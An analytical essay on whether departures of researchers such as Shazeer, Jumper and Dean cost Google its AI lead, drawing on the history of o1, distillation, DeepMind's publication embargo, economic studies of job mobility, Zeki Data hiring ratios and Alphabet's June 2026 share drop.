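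In *Jakub and Szymon*, Altman credited four people with the first ideas behind this. Two of them, Sutskever and Kaiser, had come from Google. The other two were Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor. Altman wrote the post to praise Pachocki and Sidor, so it may overstate their contribution.

Google could have used the same starting point. Wei's paper on chain-of-thought prompting came out in January 2022, more than two and a half years before o1, and he stayed at Google for at least another year. By Kaiser's account, the further step to reinforcement learning was a response to a problem that came up after he left Google. In the case of o1, Google seems to have lost the future ideas of some very good researchers more than any secrets they took with them.

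Know-how about o1 began to leave OpenAI in turn. Less than a year after the launch, Meta had recruited five of the 21 foundational contributors and had offered some pay packages worth more than $100 million, according to Kowatek's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*. By then, several other companies had built reasoning models without hiring those people. Meta must have thought that its recruits knew something useful that others hadn't worked out, or that they would make the next advance.

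Researchers also sometimes move in groups, which matters because no one person knows everything about a large project. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold, followed John Jumper from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in the summer of 2026.

### Copying from little information

Researchers can sometimes reproduce an advance without a paper or a hire from the lab that made it. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a protein-prediction contest in late 2020, and a small academic team came close to matching it within seven months. The team knew only the outline of the method, including that it used attention and predicted a protein's structure in a single system. DeepMind did not publish the exact design and training techniques until July 15, 2021, the same day the academics published their own model, RoseTTAFold.

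RoseTTAFold was good but clearly weaker than AlphaFold 2. It scored an average of 80.3% on a measure of how well a predicted shape matches the real one, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, according to Epoch AI's reading of a published chart. Epoch AI also estimates that training RoseTTAFold took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly half of what DeepMind used. The smaller amount of computing may therefore explain some of the ten-point gap, and details that the academics had to guess may explain the rest.

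More companies copied o1, and they did it faster. OpenAI told the public very little about how it had built the model. It named the approach, "large-scale reinforcement learning to reason using chain of thought," but gave no recipe (OpenAI, 2024). Several labs nevertheless released reasoning models within months. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of Epoch AI's very rough guess for o1.

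Epoch AI also reports a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. Even if that is true, OpenAI's head start was longer, because it had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it. Nobody outside the labs knows how much gossip or hiring helped other labs copy the method, so the case does not prove that public information was enough to reproduce it.

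Just knowing that a method works can be worth a lot. Suppose a new training method would be worth $200 million to a lab if it worked, and would cost $50 million to try. If the lab's researchers give it a one-in-ten chance of working, the expected benefit is $20 million, which is too little to justify trying it. If a rival then releases a model that uses the method, they might put the chance at seven in ten. The expected benefit rises to $140 million, even though they have learned nothing about how to do it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first runner did.

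A company that learned every detail of a rival's method on release day would still have to train a new model, which might take three months. The rival would keep improving in the meantime.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer copy a stronger model without knowing how that model was made. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Strictly, distillation means training on the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible next word. Outsiders usually see only the words it picks, but most people now call training on those distillation too.

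DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller open-weight models using 800,000 examples. The 32-billion-parameter model came close to R1 on a difficult math competition, scoring 72.6% to R1's 79.8%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9%. It did much better on an easier set of math problems, scoring 83.9% to R1's 97.3%, but got less than half of R1's score on graduate-level science questions. A small model can learn a narrow skill through distillation much more easily than broad ability.

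Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models without permission. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. If each exchange averaged about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), that would be 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1.

A company that relies on distillation will find it hard to overtake the one it copies. It still needs to run its own reinforcement learning, because a model learns much of its reasoning by trial and error. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing a developer needs several-fold, but not by enough to make up for a rival with ten times as much. The rival can also make distillation harder by limiting access to its best models. Google limited access to Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon at first, though it may have done so for unrelated reasons.

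Distillation requires a released model but no departures. If every researcher had stayed at Google, competitors could still have trained on Gemini's answers.

### Google's publication rules

Google has made its papers less useful to rivals by publishing more slowly. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

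The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some said the company had also held back work that made its own models look weak or exposed flaws in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research outside the company.

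The median leading model since GPT-4 has held first place for about seven weeks, so the lead would typically change three times during a six-month embargo on a paper. But an embargo delays only papers, and rivals can still see what Google's products do, distill its models and hire its staff.

The embargo also makes Google's staff more attractive to hire. When Google published the transformer, everybody got the design at once, and an author who left could offer a rival only what the paper had left out. Under an embargo, a departing researcher also knows the unpublished main result. A researcher who joined a rival in the first month could give it a five-month head start over labs waiting for the paper. Even without any documents, knowing which of ten ideas had worked might be enough, and it is hard for a former employer to detect that someone has shared this.

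Stricter publication rules may also push people to leave, since researchers build their reputations by publishing. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks where researchers and engineers work. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the stricter rules.

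That is weak evidence that the rules caused the decline. The two ratios are more than three years apart and do not show whether it sped up after the rules changed. Five current and former employees gave Nolan other explanations for the recent departures: large cash offers, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of stock in companies that had not yet gone public. DeepMind was also moving people from open-ended research to Gemini at the time, which would have put off many of the same researchers even if they could have published everything.

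Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. OpenAI had not published the method behind o1, so a researcher who mainly wanted to publish would have had little reason to go there.

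## What studies of job moves by engineers and scientists found

Stories like o1's are a poor guide to how much an ordinary job move matters, because people mostly remember the moves that came before a success. Economists have instead studied hundreds or thousands of moves at a time, usually in older industries.

Many of these studies use patents to track job moves. A patent names the inventor, the company that owns the invention and the earlier patents it builds on. If an engineer appears on one chipmaker's patents until 1986 and on another's from 1988, the engineer probably changed jobs in between. If the second company then starts citing the first one's patents more often, some knowledge probably moved too. But patent examiners add some of the citations, and an engineer who never files a patent at the new company won't show up as having moved. The method would also miss a lot at today's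 AI labs, which keep many of their training methods secret.

### Semiconductor engineers

Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, studied citations to important semiconductor inventions and the careers of major patent holders. They found that knowledge tended to stay local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley. According to the summary in Singh and Agrawal's *Recruiting for Ideas* (2010), this tendency was stronger where engineers moved more often between local companies. This does not prove that the moves spread the knowledge, because a region full of competing chipmakers gives engineers many places to work and gives companies many reasons to build on each other's inventions.

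The setting resembles that of Google's departures, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all headquartered in the same part of California. Job-hopping there also long predates the AI industry. Singh and Agrawal quote a history of Silicon Valley that puts average staff turnover at local electronics companies above 35% a year in the 1970s.

*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) tracked the patents of engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones to study when a hire brings knowledge to the new employer. Knowledge was more likely to transfer if the hiring company depended less on its own past inventions, if the engineer's expertise was far from what the company already knew, and if the engineer worked outside the company's core technology. Moves within a country and between countries worked about equally well.

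Anthropic was new in 2021 and had few past inventions to depend on, so it was in a good position to learn from the people it hired. Jumper's move to Anthropic also fits these conditions better than Shazeer's move to OpenAI, because Jumper is a protein expert who joined a company known for language models, while Shazeer moved between two leading language-model developers. But Song and colleagues measured whether knowledge moved, not how valuable it was, and a single tip about training large models could be worth more to OpenAI than many new ideas from biology.

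### How much more a company uses a recruit's ideas

Singh and Agrawal measured how hiring an inventor affects how often a company cites that inventor's earlier patents. They matched each of 3,976 patents, filed between 1981 and 1990 by inventors who later changed companies, with a patent from the same year and field whose inventor did not move. They then counted how often the hiring company cited each patent before and after the move.

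| Citations per patent per year | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | +0.0256 |
| Matched patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | +0.0010 |

After the move, the hiring company cited the recruits' patents more than six times as often as the matched patents. The move doesn't account for the whole difference, because companies tend to hire people whose work they already use. Before the move, the company was already citing the recruits' patents almost three times as often as the matched ones.

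Singh and Agrawal therefore compared the changes instead of the levels:

(0.0396 − 0.0140) − (0.0061 − 0.0051) = 0.0246

The preferred estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between individual patents, was slightly higher at 0.0283. This was 202% above the earlier rate, so the company roughly tripled its use of the recruit's ideas. A stricter set of matches, with similar citation histories before the move, gave almost the same estimate. The result could still overstate the effect of hiring if a company recruits someone because it has already decided to work on that person's subject.

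Almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own earlier inventions. Colleagues who had never worked with the recruit on a patent accounted for only about a third, and the recruit's own role stayed large for years. In those cases the company gained knowledge mainly by employing someone who already had it. Such a person can ask for high pay, and the company may lose much of the benefit when that person leaves. The pay packages that Meta offered to o1's developers are consistent with this.

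These hiring companies could already develop and patent inventions in the field. No patent study can measure how much a recruit's knowledge is worth to a new AI company that lacks the chips to use it.

Hiring many experts at once can make learning harder. *When do firms learn by hiring?* (2026) describes a computer model in which struggling companies that hire aggressively in a complex business may learn less effectively because the newcomers give conflicting advice. A simulation can show that this is possible but not how often it happens. Still, it suggests that a rival would gain less than ten times as much from hiring ten former Google researchers as from hiring one. Esade's *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge* explains that existing habits can also limit learning, because employees may resist a new method when their current ways of working fit closely together.

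### Knowledge flowing back to the former employer

Knowledge can also travel from the new employer back to the old one. Former colleagues stay friends and talk, and the people left behind may pay more attention to what the new employer publishes. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, looked for this effect among 154 semiconductor companies, using about 42,000 patents and 450 moves. They tested whether a company cited another more often if it had lost an inventor to that company in the past five years. They allowed for alliances between the two, hiring in the opposite direction, and how similar their technologies were.

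When the two companies were in different regions, the one that lost the inventor cited the other 25% more. When they were in the same metropolitan area, or the same country outside the United States, citations did not increase significantly. Corredoira and Rosenkopf argue that neighboring companies already hear about each other through suppliers, professional meetings and mutual friends, so one more contact adds little. The evidence that losing an inventor leads to more citations is not completely solid, because the effect was significant in only two of three alternative models that compared each pair of companies only with itself over time.

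Corredoira and Rosenkopf treated the whole San Francisco–San Jose area as one region, which would include both Google and OpenAI, so Shazeer's latest move probably gave Google no more insight into OpenAI than it already had. A move from DeepMind's London office to California might give it more. But in the chip industry, the former employers gained the ability to build on patents, which anybody can read. Google would find it harder to build on a training method that OpenAI keeps secret.

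Other research has found that losing staff can harm companies. Corredoira and Rosenkopf cite a study of Silicon Valley law firms, which were less likely to survive after partners left for competitors. A study of Dutch accounting firms found a similar danger, particularly when people left in groups for a nearby firm. Lawyers and accountants often take clients with them, whereas users are unlikely to stop using Gemini because an engineer resigned. The finding about group exits may apply better to Google, since a team that leaves together, like the AlphaFold researchers who followed Jumper, leaves fewer people who can replace it.

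### Why a death is a cleaner test than a resignation

People often resign for reasons connected with how their employer is doing. A lab might publish 100 good papers one year, 90 the next and 80 the year after because its subject is running out of interesting problems. Its star researcher notices and leaves, and the following year the lab publishes 70. Someone who simply compared the last two years would blame the departure for the loss of ten papers, even though the lab's output was already falling by ten a year.

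Google's recent departures raise this problem. Google had fallen behind before Shazeer and Jumper resigned, and falling behind may have caused some of the departures rather than resulted from them.

Employers' choices also distort the comparison, because rivals do not recruit at random. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, lists the quality of an inventor's work among the factors that affect who moves. A company whose researchers are in demand may differ from other companies in many ways besides losing people.

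A sudden death avoids most of this because it is unrelated to whether the person's colleagues were about to do well or badly. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) started with 10,349 leading life scientists in the United States. They found 248 who had died at 67 or younger while still active in research, and kept the 112 whose colleagues could not have seen the death coming. They compared these scientists' coauthors with similar coauthors of stars who had not died, matching them on career stage and on how their output had developed up to that point.

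After a star died, their coauthors' output, with better papers counted for more, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Stars had an average of 47 coauthors in the data, so the total loss equaled the output of about two to four typical coauthors, on top of the star's own work.

The most likely cause was the loss of the star's ideas, since coauthors who worked on closely related subjects lost more than others. Coauthors whose star had good connections to the main funding agency lost no more than the rest, and current collaborators did only slightly worse than former ones, so neither the loss of those connections nor the interruption of joint projects can explain the result.

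The decline also took several years to appear, according to MIT News's report on the first version of the study. If Google's remaining researchers respond the same way, the exits of summer 2026 would have had little effect on their work by December.

A resignation can widen the gap between two companies more than a death would, because a dead scientist's future ideas are lost to everyone, while those of a researcher who joins a rival help the rival. On the other hand, someone who has resigned can still publish papers and talk to old friends. The coauthors in the study were also independent professors, many with their own labs, who could not assign hundreds of people and a great many chips to a problem when a leader left, as Google can.

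Losing a star can also make room for other people. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. The deceased star's collaborators published far fewer papers in the field, but other scientists published 8.6% more, and those extra papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Something similar could happen inside an AI company, where a departing leader's favorite projects may have been using chips that other researchers wanted, but nobody has measured whether it does.

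### AI workers

Two recent studies look specifically at AI workers. They use online professional profiles instead of patents, so they can follow people who never invented anything patentable.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, drew on about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. They searched job titles and descriptions for 213 AI-related terms. They counted people who left an AI job at one listed company for a job at another between 2010 and 2022, within the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia.

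AI hiring became more concentrated. Across the three regions, the tenth of companies that hired the most took 73.0% of these workers in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. For other workers, the top tenth's share was about 83% throughout, so AI hiring had become more like ordinary hiring but was still less concentrated.

Li and colleagues also ranked companies by how central they were to the movement of AI workers, using PageRank, the method that Google's founders invented to rank web pages. A company scores highly if it hires from companies that themselves score highly:

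PRᵢ = (1 − α)/N + α Σⱼ PRⱼ (wⱼᵢ / sⱼ)

Here N is the number of companies, wⱼᵢ is the number of workers who moved from company j to company i, sⱼ is the total number who left j for any company in the network, and α is 0.85. If ten AI workers leave company j and three of them join company i, then i receives three tenths of j's score, multiplied by 0.85. Their departure does not directly lower j's score, so the ranking cannot measure how much a departure harms the company.

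Li and colleagues call the top tenth of companies on this ranking the core. Its membership changed much faster for AI workers than for other workers.

| Average per year, 2010–2022 | Core companies that stayed in: AI | Core companies that stayed in: other work | Outsiders that entered: AI | Outsiders that entered: other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.6% | 90.5% | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Europe | 66.9% | 91.0% | 4.1% | 1.2% |
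| Southeast Asia | 32.0% | 79.8% | 7.4% | 2.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that outsiders can still reach a central position. They are probably right, but their finding has little bearing on the race to build frontier models. The American network had 2,255 companies in 2022, so its core was roughly 225 companies, and a company near the bottom of the core could drop out by hiring slightly fewer people. Some of the extra turnover in the core may be noise, since far fewer people move between AI jobs than between other jobs. Amazon ranked first in 2022 and Alphabet second.

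The study also leaves out researchers' moves from Google to OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that matter most here, because neither was listed on a stock exchange. Its data end in 2022, the year OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

Investors seem to value a central position. A rise of one standard deviation on the (logarithmic) ranking score was associated with a 2.3% higher company value the next year, after Li and colleagues controlled for the number of AI workers and the company's assets. Companies that jumped up the ranking became about 10% more valuable than similar companies that did not, although their earnings showed no clear improvement. Good prospects could attract both workers and investors, so the hiring may not have caused the rise. If it did, the effect would be especially useful to a frontier lab, which needs investors' money to buy computing power.

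In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) tested whether companies become more productive by hiring AI workers from companies that employ a lot of them. They used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 and the accounts of 3,502 listed American companies. They calculated each company's "AI pool," the average share of AI workers at the companies it had hired from. A company that hired ten AI workers, six from a company where 5% of the staff worked on AI and four from one where 1% did, would have an AI pool of 3.4%.

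The effect was real but small. Doubling the AI pool was associated with about a third of one percent more sales from the same labor, capital and materials. Earlier studies had found effects four to six times as large for general IT workers. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe AI spillovers as two to three times larger than IT spillovers, because AI workers made up only 0.2% of the workforce and IT workers about 2%. Dividing each effect by that group's share of the workforce does give a larger figure for AI, but the ratio is closer to two than three.

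Better-run companies may also hire from better places, so Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete agreements, which stop people from joining a competitor. The effect stayed positive but grew so much that they drew conclusions only about its direction. California bans such agreements, which helps explain why Google's researchers there can leave for OpenAI so easily.

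The study covers about 1.2 million AI workers, most of whom did work very different from training a frontier model. An average over so many people is very weak evidence of the value of a single researcher such as Shazeer, and sales are a poor measure of success for a lab that spends years on research before it has a product.

Wang and colleagues claim that the gains came mainly from hiring people who had worked at companies that ran many quick experiments or at "flat" companies, meaning those with few layers of management. But they measured flatness by dividing the number of employees by the number of management levels, which is capped at 12. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a startup with 60 employees and six levels scores 10. Almost any very large company therefore counts as flatter than almost any startup, so the result may largely reflect the benefit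 of hiring from big companies like Google.

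## The argument that departures cost Google its lead

When Jeff Dean and three colleagues quit in August 2026, some former Google employees thought the company's time among the AI leaders was over. Axios quoted Peter J. Liu, who noted that Gemini's leaders had now gone and predicted, "More talent will be leaving." Rohan Anil, a former Google engineer and co-founder of the startup Core Automation, wrote, "it's so over." Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, had been more careful in June, saying the exits of Shazeer and Jumper raised the concern that Google was "losing the war for talent at the frontier of AI" (Quartz, 2026).

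These are short comments, and they leave out how a resignation turns into a lost lead. The full argument needs four premises:

1. Google held know-how that its rivals lacked.
2. The people who left took that know-how with them, or were able to recreate it.
3. Rivals used it to overtake Google.
4. Google could not replace what it had lost.

All four have to be true of the same people at about the same time. If Google had unique know-how in 2017 and trailed rivals in 2026, the two facts may be unrelated.

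### How well the premises hold

Google had know-how that its rivals lacked in 2017, when hardly anybody outside the company had trained a transformer. But it shared much of that know-how by publishing the design in "Attention Is All You Need" and releasing the code. By 2021, when most of the paper's remaining authors left, OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 and had plenty of practical experience.

People who left in 2026 probably knew more unpublished information than those who left earlier, because Google had started to delay publishing its strategic papers by six months. But Google was by then behind OpenAI and Anthropic, especially in coding, and departing researchers could not bring rivals skills that Google lacked. Those rivals may have been more interested in the recruits' future ideas. OpenAI hired Shazeer to lead research on AI architecture, according to the Chinese financial news service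 财联社's *OpenAI、Anthropic左右开弓挖人，谷歌遭遇近一年最惨一跌* (2026).

Character.AI shows that researchers who leave Google can recreate what they built there. Shazeer and de Freitas had worked on a chatbot at Google, and within a few years they built a popular one of their own. But Character.AI never had the leading model because it lacked the resources to stay at the frontier, and both founders went back to Google in 2024. The argument is easier to defend for people who joined OpenAI or Anthropic, which already had money and chips.

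Rivals did overtake Google, and former Google researchers worked on some of the models that did so, but it is hard to show that the rivals needed those researchers. In August, *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google's best released model trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese lab, according to Artificial Analysis. It is unlikely that five companies each hired a crucial researcher from Google in the same year. A simpler explanation is that Google slowed down while its rivals kept improving at their usual speed. Departures could still have caused that slowdown, but the harm would then have come from Google losing researchers rather than from rivals gaining them.

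Google acted as though some of its researchers were very hard to replace. The deal that brought Shazeer back in 2024 cost a reported $2.7 billion, and Kahn reports that Google has given some DeepMind researchers special stock options on a faster schedule to stop companies such as Meta from luring them away.

High pay shows only that replacing someone is expensive, though. Google's brief lead in November 2025 doesn't settle the matter, because Shazeer was back and helping to run Gemini. Gemini 4's recovery in the fall of 2026 is better evidence against the premise, since Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals had all left by then. But they had probably worked on the early stages of the model's development, and studies of scientists who lost a star colleague found that the damage took several years to appear.

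### LaMDA and the cost of caution

Another possible explanation for how Google fell behind in chatbots is that its caution about releasing AI products caused both the departures and the lost lead. If so, keeping the researchers would not have preserved the lead.

The clearest example is LaMDA, which Google was so slow to turn into a product that Shazeer, one of its best researchers, quit in 2021. According to Kahn, Shazeer is thought to have written an anonymous memo before he left, later leaked, arguing that Google had become too bureaucratic and risk-averse to beat smaller rivals. The same caution left the market open to OpenAI a year later.

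To see how much the departures mattered on their own, suppose nobody leaves Google from 2021 on but its release policy stays the same. In November 2022, Shazeer and de Freitas are still at Google, and LaMDA, or a better version of it, is still an internal project. OpenAI already knows how to train a model on people's preferences and has a GPT-3.5 model that finished training early that year. Without Kaiser and the five Google employees who reportedly helped prepare ChatGPT for launch, its chatbot might come out a few months later or work less well. But OpenAI still releases one first, because Google isn't planning to release one at all.

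The argument that departures cost Google its lead is stronger for the early moves to OpenAI than for the exits of the transformer's authors in 2021, though the later ones are more famous. If Sutskever had stayed at Google in 2015, he would not have become OpenAI's research director, and nobody at OpenAI would have suggested trying the transformer in 2017. If Dario Amodei had also stayed at Google, OpenAI would have had to develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 without him. It might have found other people who were just as good, or it might never have become a serious rival.

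Suppose instead that Google changes its policy in late 2021 and decides to release LaMDA. Shazeer and de Freitas still leave, perhaps because they want their own company, and the rest of the team launches the chatbot in the spring of 2022. Google then has the first well-known chatbot, more than six months before ChatGPT arrives in November. It can offer the chatbot to its existing users, and its researchers can learn from their questions where the model fails.

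That outcome isn't certain. LaMDA might have been too unreliable to attract many users, or its output might have been offensive enough for Google to withdraw it. Google's defenders told Kahn that a company with billions of users and large profits can't take the same chances as a startup. Being first with a chatbot would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, so Google could have had the most popular chatbot and still lost the lead in model quality.

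Changing the policy thus seems to matter more than keeping the people, at least for who came first, but the two are connected. If Google had released LaMDA, Shazeer would have had much less reason to leave, and a Google that kept him might have answered GPT-4 sooner. Google's caution may therefore have hurt it partly through his departure, which kept him away for most of the next three years. Researchers who stayed could also have persuaded Google to release more, though Shazeer had apparently tried this and failed.

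ChatGPT made Google less cautious about releasing products, but researchers kept leaving, and some now objected to the new priorities. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." It would have been hard for Google to find a policy that kept both these researchers and Shazeer, who had left because it released too little.

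### Zeki Data's count of hires and exits

The most detailed figures on DeepMind's staff come from Zeki Data, the British company that produced the ratios Nolan reported in August 2026. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. By the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind was hiring about two people for every one who left, so it was still gaining staff. Its research and engineering workforce has grown by about 27% a year.

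The ratio could have fallen from 12 hires per exit in 2023 to two because hiring slowed, even if no one became more likely to leave. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and loses 10% of them every year. To double in size in a year, it has to hire 1,100 people while 100 leave, which is 11 hires per exit. To grow by 10%, it has to hire only 200 while 100 leave, which is two hires per exit.

The same calculation favors young companies because they hire quickly. In 2025 Anthropic had 22 hires per exit, OpenAI had 5.7 and Meta had 3. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year, so its ratio would be high even if its people left at an ordinary rate.

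The starting ratio of 12 to one may also be too high, because Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in that quarter. If Zeki counted people who moved over from Brain as new hires, the decline since then is smaller than it looks.

Europe provides better evidence that DeepMind has become less dominant. In 2022–23 the lab made 49% of all research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%, the steepest regional decline that Zeki recorded for any major lab. Part of the decline came from competition as Mistral AI and Anthropic grew there. But if hiring in the region increased by 23% a year, as it did across the industry, DeepMind also hired roughly 30% fewer people in 2025–26 than in 2022–23.

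Zeki also reports that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text. Over 12 months, 19.2% of the people who left specialized in these areas, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. This is a loss only as a proportion, and the number of specialists could still have grown. At two hires per exit, DeepMind would lose about 19 specialists and gain about 31 for every 100 people who left. The number would have fallen only if DeepMind had made fewer than about 1.2 hires per exit.

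Of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 named authors, 13 have left DeepMind. The paper came out five years before Zeki compiled its data, so the departures work out at about 11% a year, well below the 35% turnover of Silicon Valley's electronics companies in the 1970s. DeepMind itself also broke up much of the team, reassigning most of the authors to Gemini, nuclear fusion and other projects in the year to July 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites. Losing AlphaFold's authors is also weak evidence about Gemini.

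Of the staff who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If hiring former DeepMind staff were the main reason a rival pulled ahead, Meta should have gained more than OpenAI, yet OpenAI had the stronger models. A simple count can't settle this, since one person who has run a large training project may be worth more to a rival than 20 who have not.

Zeki's method makes that problem worse because it excludes managers and executives. Shazeer and Jumper were vice presidents and Dean was chief scientist, so the count may leave out all three. The method also relies on what people make public, so someone who changes jobs without announcing it may not appear for months. The figures show that DeepMind is not running out of researchers, but they can't show whether it has lost the few people it most needed.

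### Gemini 3.5 Pro and the exits of 2026

The events of 2026 seem at first to be the strongest evidence for the argument. Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May and planned to release it widely in June. Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, resigned in mid-June. Google missed the June target, and by August 13 it had missed three release dates, according to Nolan.

The order of events suggests that the departures did not cost Google its lead, because its problems were well under way before Shazeer and Jumper announced in June that they were leaving. Gemini 3 put Google in front the previous November, but only briefly. In April, as Anthropic showed off a preview of its Claude Mythos model, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees that the lab had to move faster, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026). The gap with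 OpenAI's best model had already reached six points on the ECI that month. 财联社 also cites a former employee's account, published the week of the resignations, that Google had struggled to sell AI coding tools to businesses.

This raises the possibility that falling behind caused the departures, rather than the reverse. The engineers who spoke to Nolan said their colleagues left partly out of frustration with Google's coding results. Being behind also makes rivals' offers harder to resist, because ambitious researchers would prefer to work on the best model and stock in a company that is winning is more attractive.

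Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper several times, doubted that money was the main reason for his move and thought he must have seen a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic. Kahn considered this much worse news for Google than a pay dispute, because a company can match a pay offer more easily than it can change where the best research is happening. A move for that reason is also what we would expect if Google's weakness preceded the departures.

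Axios reported that several employees said publicly that they had resigned over an April agreement that lets the Pentagon use Google's technology. They might have left even if Gemini had led the AI race.

By August, Google had delayed its new flagship model by two months because internal tests showed it trailing rivals in areas such as coding, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for the article in The Business Times. Employees who complained to Nolan of sinking morale cited it as a reason for the departures, not for the delay.

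Shazeer announced his exit on June 18, less than two weeks before the end of the month in which the model was due. Developers normally finish most of a model's training well before the release, so losing his ideas that late should have had little effect on whether the model met its June date, the first it missed. His departure could have disrupted the final weeks of work, when a team fixes weaknesses and decides whether the model is good enough. It could also have contributed to the delays in July and August.

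People usually decide to leave some time before they announce it, and a leader negotiating with a rival may already be paying less attention to the job. So Shazeer's departure probably began to matter before June. But it could explain the gap in April only if he had lost interest during the winter, while Google was developing the models that fell behind, and there is no evidence that he had.

Supporters of the argument could instead blame earlier departures. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind in 2024 to found Reflection AI, and Silver left in early 2026. Silver and Antonoglou had worked on AlphaGo, which was built on reinforcement learning, a method that later became central to reasoning models. Google might well have been stronger in 2026 if they had all stayed. But Laskin and Antonoglou had been gone for more than a year when Gemini 3 took first place, so Google could evidently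 build a leading model without them.

In June, *Jim Cramer Calls Noam Shazeer's Jump to OpenAI a 'Coup'* (Ehsan, 2026) suggested judging whether Google would miss Shazeer by whether Gemini releases slowed in the second half of the year and whether other senior Gemini researchers left. Releases of the most capable models stopped during the summer but sped up sharply in the fall. Vinyals and Dean, who had also led Gemini's technical work, left within two months, but they founded their own company rather than following Shazeer to OpenAI. Neither test separates the effects of Shazeer's exit from those of earlier problems.

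Falling behind in coding could have helped push people out of Google, and their departure could then have made it harder to catch up. If this had become a downward spiral, Google should have fallen further behind in the fall, but Gemini 4 narrowed the gap. The evidence leaves room only for a smaller claim, that the exits may have lengthened a delay that had other causes.

### Alphabet's share price on June 22

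Alphabet's shares fell 5% on Monday, June 22, their largest one-day drop since May 2025. Jumper had announced his move during the three-day weekend just before. Kahn and Quartz both attributed the fall to news of the two resignations. If they were right, investors thought the two researchers were worth more than $200 billion to Google.

Other large technology companies fell that day too. These are the closing changes given by WDBO's *US stocks drift after oil prices ease and Big Tech stocks fall* (2026) and, for Microsoft, Meta and Micron, by Trading Economics' *US Stocks Close Mixed Pressured by Megacaps* (2026):

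| Company or index | Change on June 22, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | −5.0% |
| Amazon | −4.7% |
| Microsoft | −3.2% |
| Meta | −2.7% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.3% |
| S&P 500 | −0.4% |
| SpaceX | −16.4% |
| Micron (memory chips) | +6.8% |

Amazon's shares fell almost as much as Alphabet's, although Amazon had not lost a Nobel laureate. Investors were selling shares in companies that spend heavily on AI data centers and buying shares in some of their suppliers. Chauhan and Dikshit (2026) reported that day, in *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow*, that David Wagner, a fund manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, called the decline a "broader sector pullback" over this spending.

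A rough way to isolate the news about Alphabet is to subtract the average change of similar companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta fell by an average of 3.5%, so:

−5.0% − (−3.5%) = −1.5 percentage points

Some of that remainder came from SpaceX. Alphabet held 551.2 million SpaceX shares at the end of June, according to Reuters' *Alphabet's SpaceX bet grows to $94b* (2026). SpaceX shares fell about $30 on June 22, so if Alphabet owned the same number that day, its stake lost around $17 billion, or 0.4% of Alphabet's value. That leaves a fall of about 1.1%, or roughly $45 billion, to be explained by the resignations and any other news about Alphabet.

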